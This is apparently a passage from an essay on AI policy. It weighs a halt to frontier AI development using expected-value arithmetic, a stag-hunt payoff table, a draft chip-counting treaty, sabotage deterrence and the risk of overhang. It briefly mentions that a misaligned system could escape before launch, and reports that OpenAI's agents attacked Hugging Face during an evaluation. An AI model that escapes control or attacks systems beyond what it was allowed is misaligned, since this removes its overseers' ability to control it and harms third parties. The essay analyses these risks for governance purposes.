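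The same reasoning counts against very strict conditions for ending a halt. If the AI risk started at 1% and fell by a fifth each year, the first year of delay would remove 0.2 percentage points. That is less than the 0.75% of people who die each year, so it would not justify even one year of delay by that measure. Measured against the civilisational rate, only four years of delay would be justified. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

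A year-by-year test suits research that makes steady progress, but it would be misleading for MIRI's plan, in which the risk might hardly change for decades and then drop once enhanced researchers finished their work. Suppose the risk stayed at 90% for 30 years and then fell to 10%. At an annual death rate of 0.75%, a person alive at the start would have about an 80% chance of living to see the launch and a 72% chance of also surviving it, compared with a 10% chance of surviving an immediate launch. These figures are invented, but they show that even a very long halt can be in the interest of people alive today if the danger is high enough and the plan for reducing it works.

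Bostrom also argues that a pause is most valuable late in development. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, they can study it and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a burst of progress in the first weeks and months. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, people should even speed up development to reach that stage sooner.

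This advice assumes that people can keep a finished system harmless while they study it. But a misaligned system above the danger level could escape before anyone chose to launch it, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anyone who expects a sharp left turn has reason to pause earlier, even though research on weaker systems may teach them less.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the online discussion of the paper, he told critics that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be one component of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. But counting future people does not remove the case for taking some risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI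 deployment risk*, examined the choice for humanity as a whole and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

### Why a rival might also hold back

Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction changes countries' incentives to rush AI development, because a country that rushes may destroy itself along with everyone else. Even people who would welcome a worldwide halt often assume that no country would keep to it. They see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other side does.

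In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't assign values to the outcomes in which humanity survives. For illustration, suppose the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world they share at 0.75, and extinction at 0, and that each side is equally likely to win a race. The country's expected results are as follows:

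| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. If the rival sees the situation the same way, both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes, since neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

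Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. A government that announces its rival will never stop may therefore help make that true.

Whether a halt could hold also depends on how much safety it would bring. If the risk after a halt were above one third instead of 10%, the country would gain by rushing even if its rival held back, so a halt that produces no safety research is harder to sustain. But a close race might be more dangerous than a single project, because either side's system could cause the disaster. If the extinction risk in a race were 80%, the country's result from racing would fall to 0.15, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

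Carlsmith does not claim that real governments see the risks this way. A leader who thinks extinction is very unlikely will expect to gain by rushing in every case, and might refuse even an agreement that both sides would keep. But the example does show that persuading governments of the danger could change their behaviour, even if they trust and like one another no more than before.

### Counting chips

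Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. At first, only those two would sit on an executive council, and each could gather its own evidence about the other's compliance.

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
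|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep increasing what the same amount of computation can achieve. People could keep using existing models.

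Governments can enforce such limits because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Coalition members would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to large data centres until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

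An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit and two weeks to reach the lower one. Inspectors could therefore hope to prevent large illegal runs but would probably miss many small ones. A hundred such clusters, together worth about $50 million, could in principle reach the upper limit in two weeks if their owners found an efficient way to link them over ordinary connections. The coalition would have to look for coordinated groups of small clusters as well as for large data centres.

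Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but they warn that later advances could weaken it. By September 2026 OpenAI had released a model with critical cyber capabilities. A halt that left existing models in use would now start with more dangerous models than it would have a year earlier, and those models could still improve through memory and better tools.

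### Algorithms and secret research

Better training methods are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. If a halt stopped the leaders while this continued elsewhere, a secret project with a fraction f of their computing power could match them after

8 × log₂(1/f) months.

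With a tenth of the leaders' computing power, it would need a little over two years, and with a hundredth, nearly four and a half. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the estimate for a tenth ranges from about 17 months to almost four years.

Researchers use large amounts of computing power to test new methods, so a halt that restricted chips would probably slow their progress, though automated research could speed it up again. Any fixed limit on training would become less strict over time as methods improve. At the estimated rate of improvement, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after 27 months what takes 10²⁵ at the start.

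The draft treaty therefore restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Coalition members would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could enforce such a ban fairly well at home, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. Checking another government's compliance is much harder. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, so the Soviet Union was able to run a huge weapons programme for years after joining it.

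He also worries that governments would need surveillance far more intrusive than counting chips to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. Without it, each side might comply on chips but keep a secret research programme, assuming the other had one too. That would limit how long the halt could last and erode trust throughout.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could still be reasonably confident that controlling chips would prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years. That would be enough time for a good deal of automated alignment research, and he expects the first few years of extra research to be the most valuable. It would probably be too short for MIRI's plan, which depends on the research restrictions.

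Carlsmith's plan has a problem that MIRI's avoids. Before a country moved to the next level of capability, others would want evidence that the step was safe, and that evidence might reveal the country's best algorithms. Within one country, a regulator can examine such secrets without passing them to competitors. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, so each government would expect leaks. Leaked algorithms could also reach secret projects and shorten the halt. Countries could agree to share the information openly, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted evaluation or a more neutral body might help, but he has no complete solution.

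### Holding rivals back by threat

Some countries may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses, and then use sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt projects trying to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such threats could restrain the great powers without a treaty. A superintelligence would endanger rival countries whether or not its developer controlled it, so those countries have a reason to sabotage any project to build one. They could covertly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they believe the leading AI powers are already in this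 situation. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

The threat of sabotage gives countries that distrust each other a reason to hold back, and it requires no international body. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it works only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. The paper lists earlier cases of sabotage, including attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The record is mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

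Identifying a dangerous project may be harder than attacking one. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even with OpenAI's cooperation, and foreign spies would usually know less. A government might attack a harmless project by mistake or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. Companies are also improving their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Carlsmith shares that worry, but he thinks the threat of force could support a treaty. For instance, countries could build approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

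A bid for dominance can provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a threat to their survival, whether or not it could shift the balance of power. The paper suggests that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

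### The danger of a sudden restart

Opponents of a halt often warn of overhang. If a halt stops large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a very large advance as soon as it ends. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, two years of better algorithms would let the same chips do the work of eight times as many. If the world's stock of AI chips also quadrupled in that time, the next models could be trained with 32 times as much effective computing power.

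Overhang is especially harmful to an avoidance strategy because a sudden restart could carry a developer past the usefulness and danger levels at once. *We're Not Ready* describes how this could happen after a temporary ban on large training runs alone. Progress after the ban could be much faster than it would otherwise have been, and the international race could be more intense.

The size of the overhang depends on the halt's rules. yams replies in *yams's Shortform* that nobody can judge the objection without a concrete proposal and a calculation. He notes that companies are building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres, and that AI has also increased chip production. If demand for more capable AI drives this expansion, a long halt would slow it, although companies would still want chips to run existing models. The draft treaty also restricts algorithmic research,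 which would reduce the overhang further. A coalition that still controlled the chips could also end the halt by raising the training limit gradually.

This objection applies most strongly to a short pause with a fixed end date. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but few of them defended that length. Critics observed that companies might need six months to prepare their next large model anyway. One reply to *AI pause will likely backfire* was that advocates wanted a pause as a stopgap while governments agreed on stronger international rules. That would answer the objection if the rules were ready before the pause ended.

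### Power and lost ground

Carlsmith's greatest concern is that a halt could concentrate power. He worries less about national regulators, because an agency can certify aircraft without building any. But there is no neutral agency above the great powers, so whoever decided which AI projects could proceed might also control the most capable systems. Governments might merge all advanced development into one international project, or a single country might enforce the halt through military superiority. Bostrom fears that enforcing a halt could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary halt could become permanent.

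Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think continued racing would create more. Racing can also concentrate power in the company or country that wins. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding expiry dates so that governments have to renew their consent. But expiry dates would also make it easier to abandon the halt before the research had finished.

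A halt could also erase democracies' lead. A country that is behind can use the time to catch up, although a treaty could in theory freeze every country in its present position. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this risk, since a dictatorship with superintelligent AI might never fall.

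In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them. The plan would protect the lead, but it requires the democracies to race first. It could also provoke the preventive attacks that Patell and Guest describe. The United States would give up less by halting while China was a few months behind than by halting with a lead of several years.

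Failed attempts at a halt can do harm as well. Bostrom lists several ways, including:

- People stop too early, conclude that it was pointless, and refuse to stop later when it matters.
- An exemption for national security moves the work from companies to the military, where fewer people can see it.
- Campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, so governments ignore the next warning.

He gives no probabilities for these possibilities. Most would be less likely under a halt with a clear trigger and effective verification, but governments would find that kind of halt hardest to negotiate.

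### What companies and governments have agreed

As of December 2026, the main public commitments fell well short of a halt. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Neither pledge limits how capable a model the company may train. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

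On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, and Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could reduce the risk that either side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either check what the other is training.

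Then in November, Pachocki proposed common limits and Anthropic delayed its next model. In the race example, outside evaluators could be the most useful of these steps, because they could give each company evidence about whether its rivals were holding back. Between countries, only inspections like those in the draft treaty would provide comparable evidence.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks sceptics wrongly assume the dangers will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in what existing systems can do, and governments may become more willing to act. He is less hopeful about an immediate agreement on AI systems that improve themselves. If progress speeds up sharply once such systems exist, the first company to build one could gain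 the equivalent of many years' lead, and its rivals would have a stronger reason to race.
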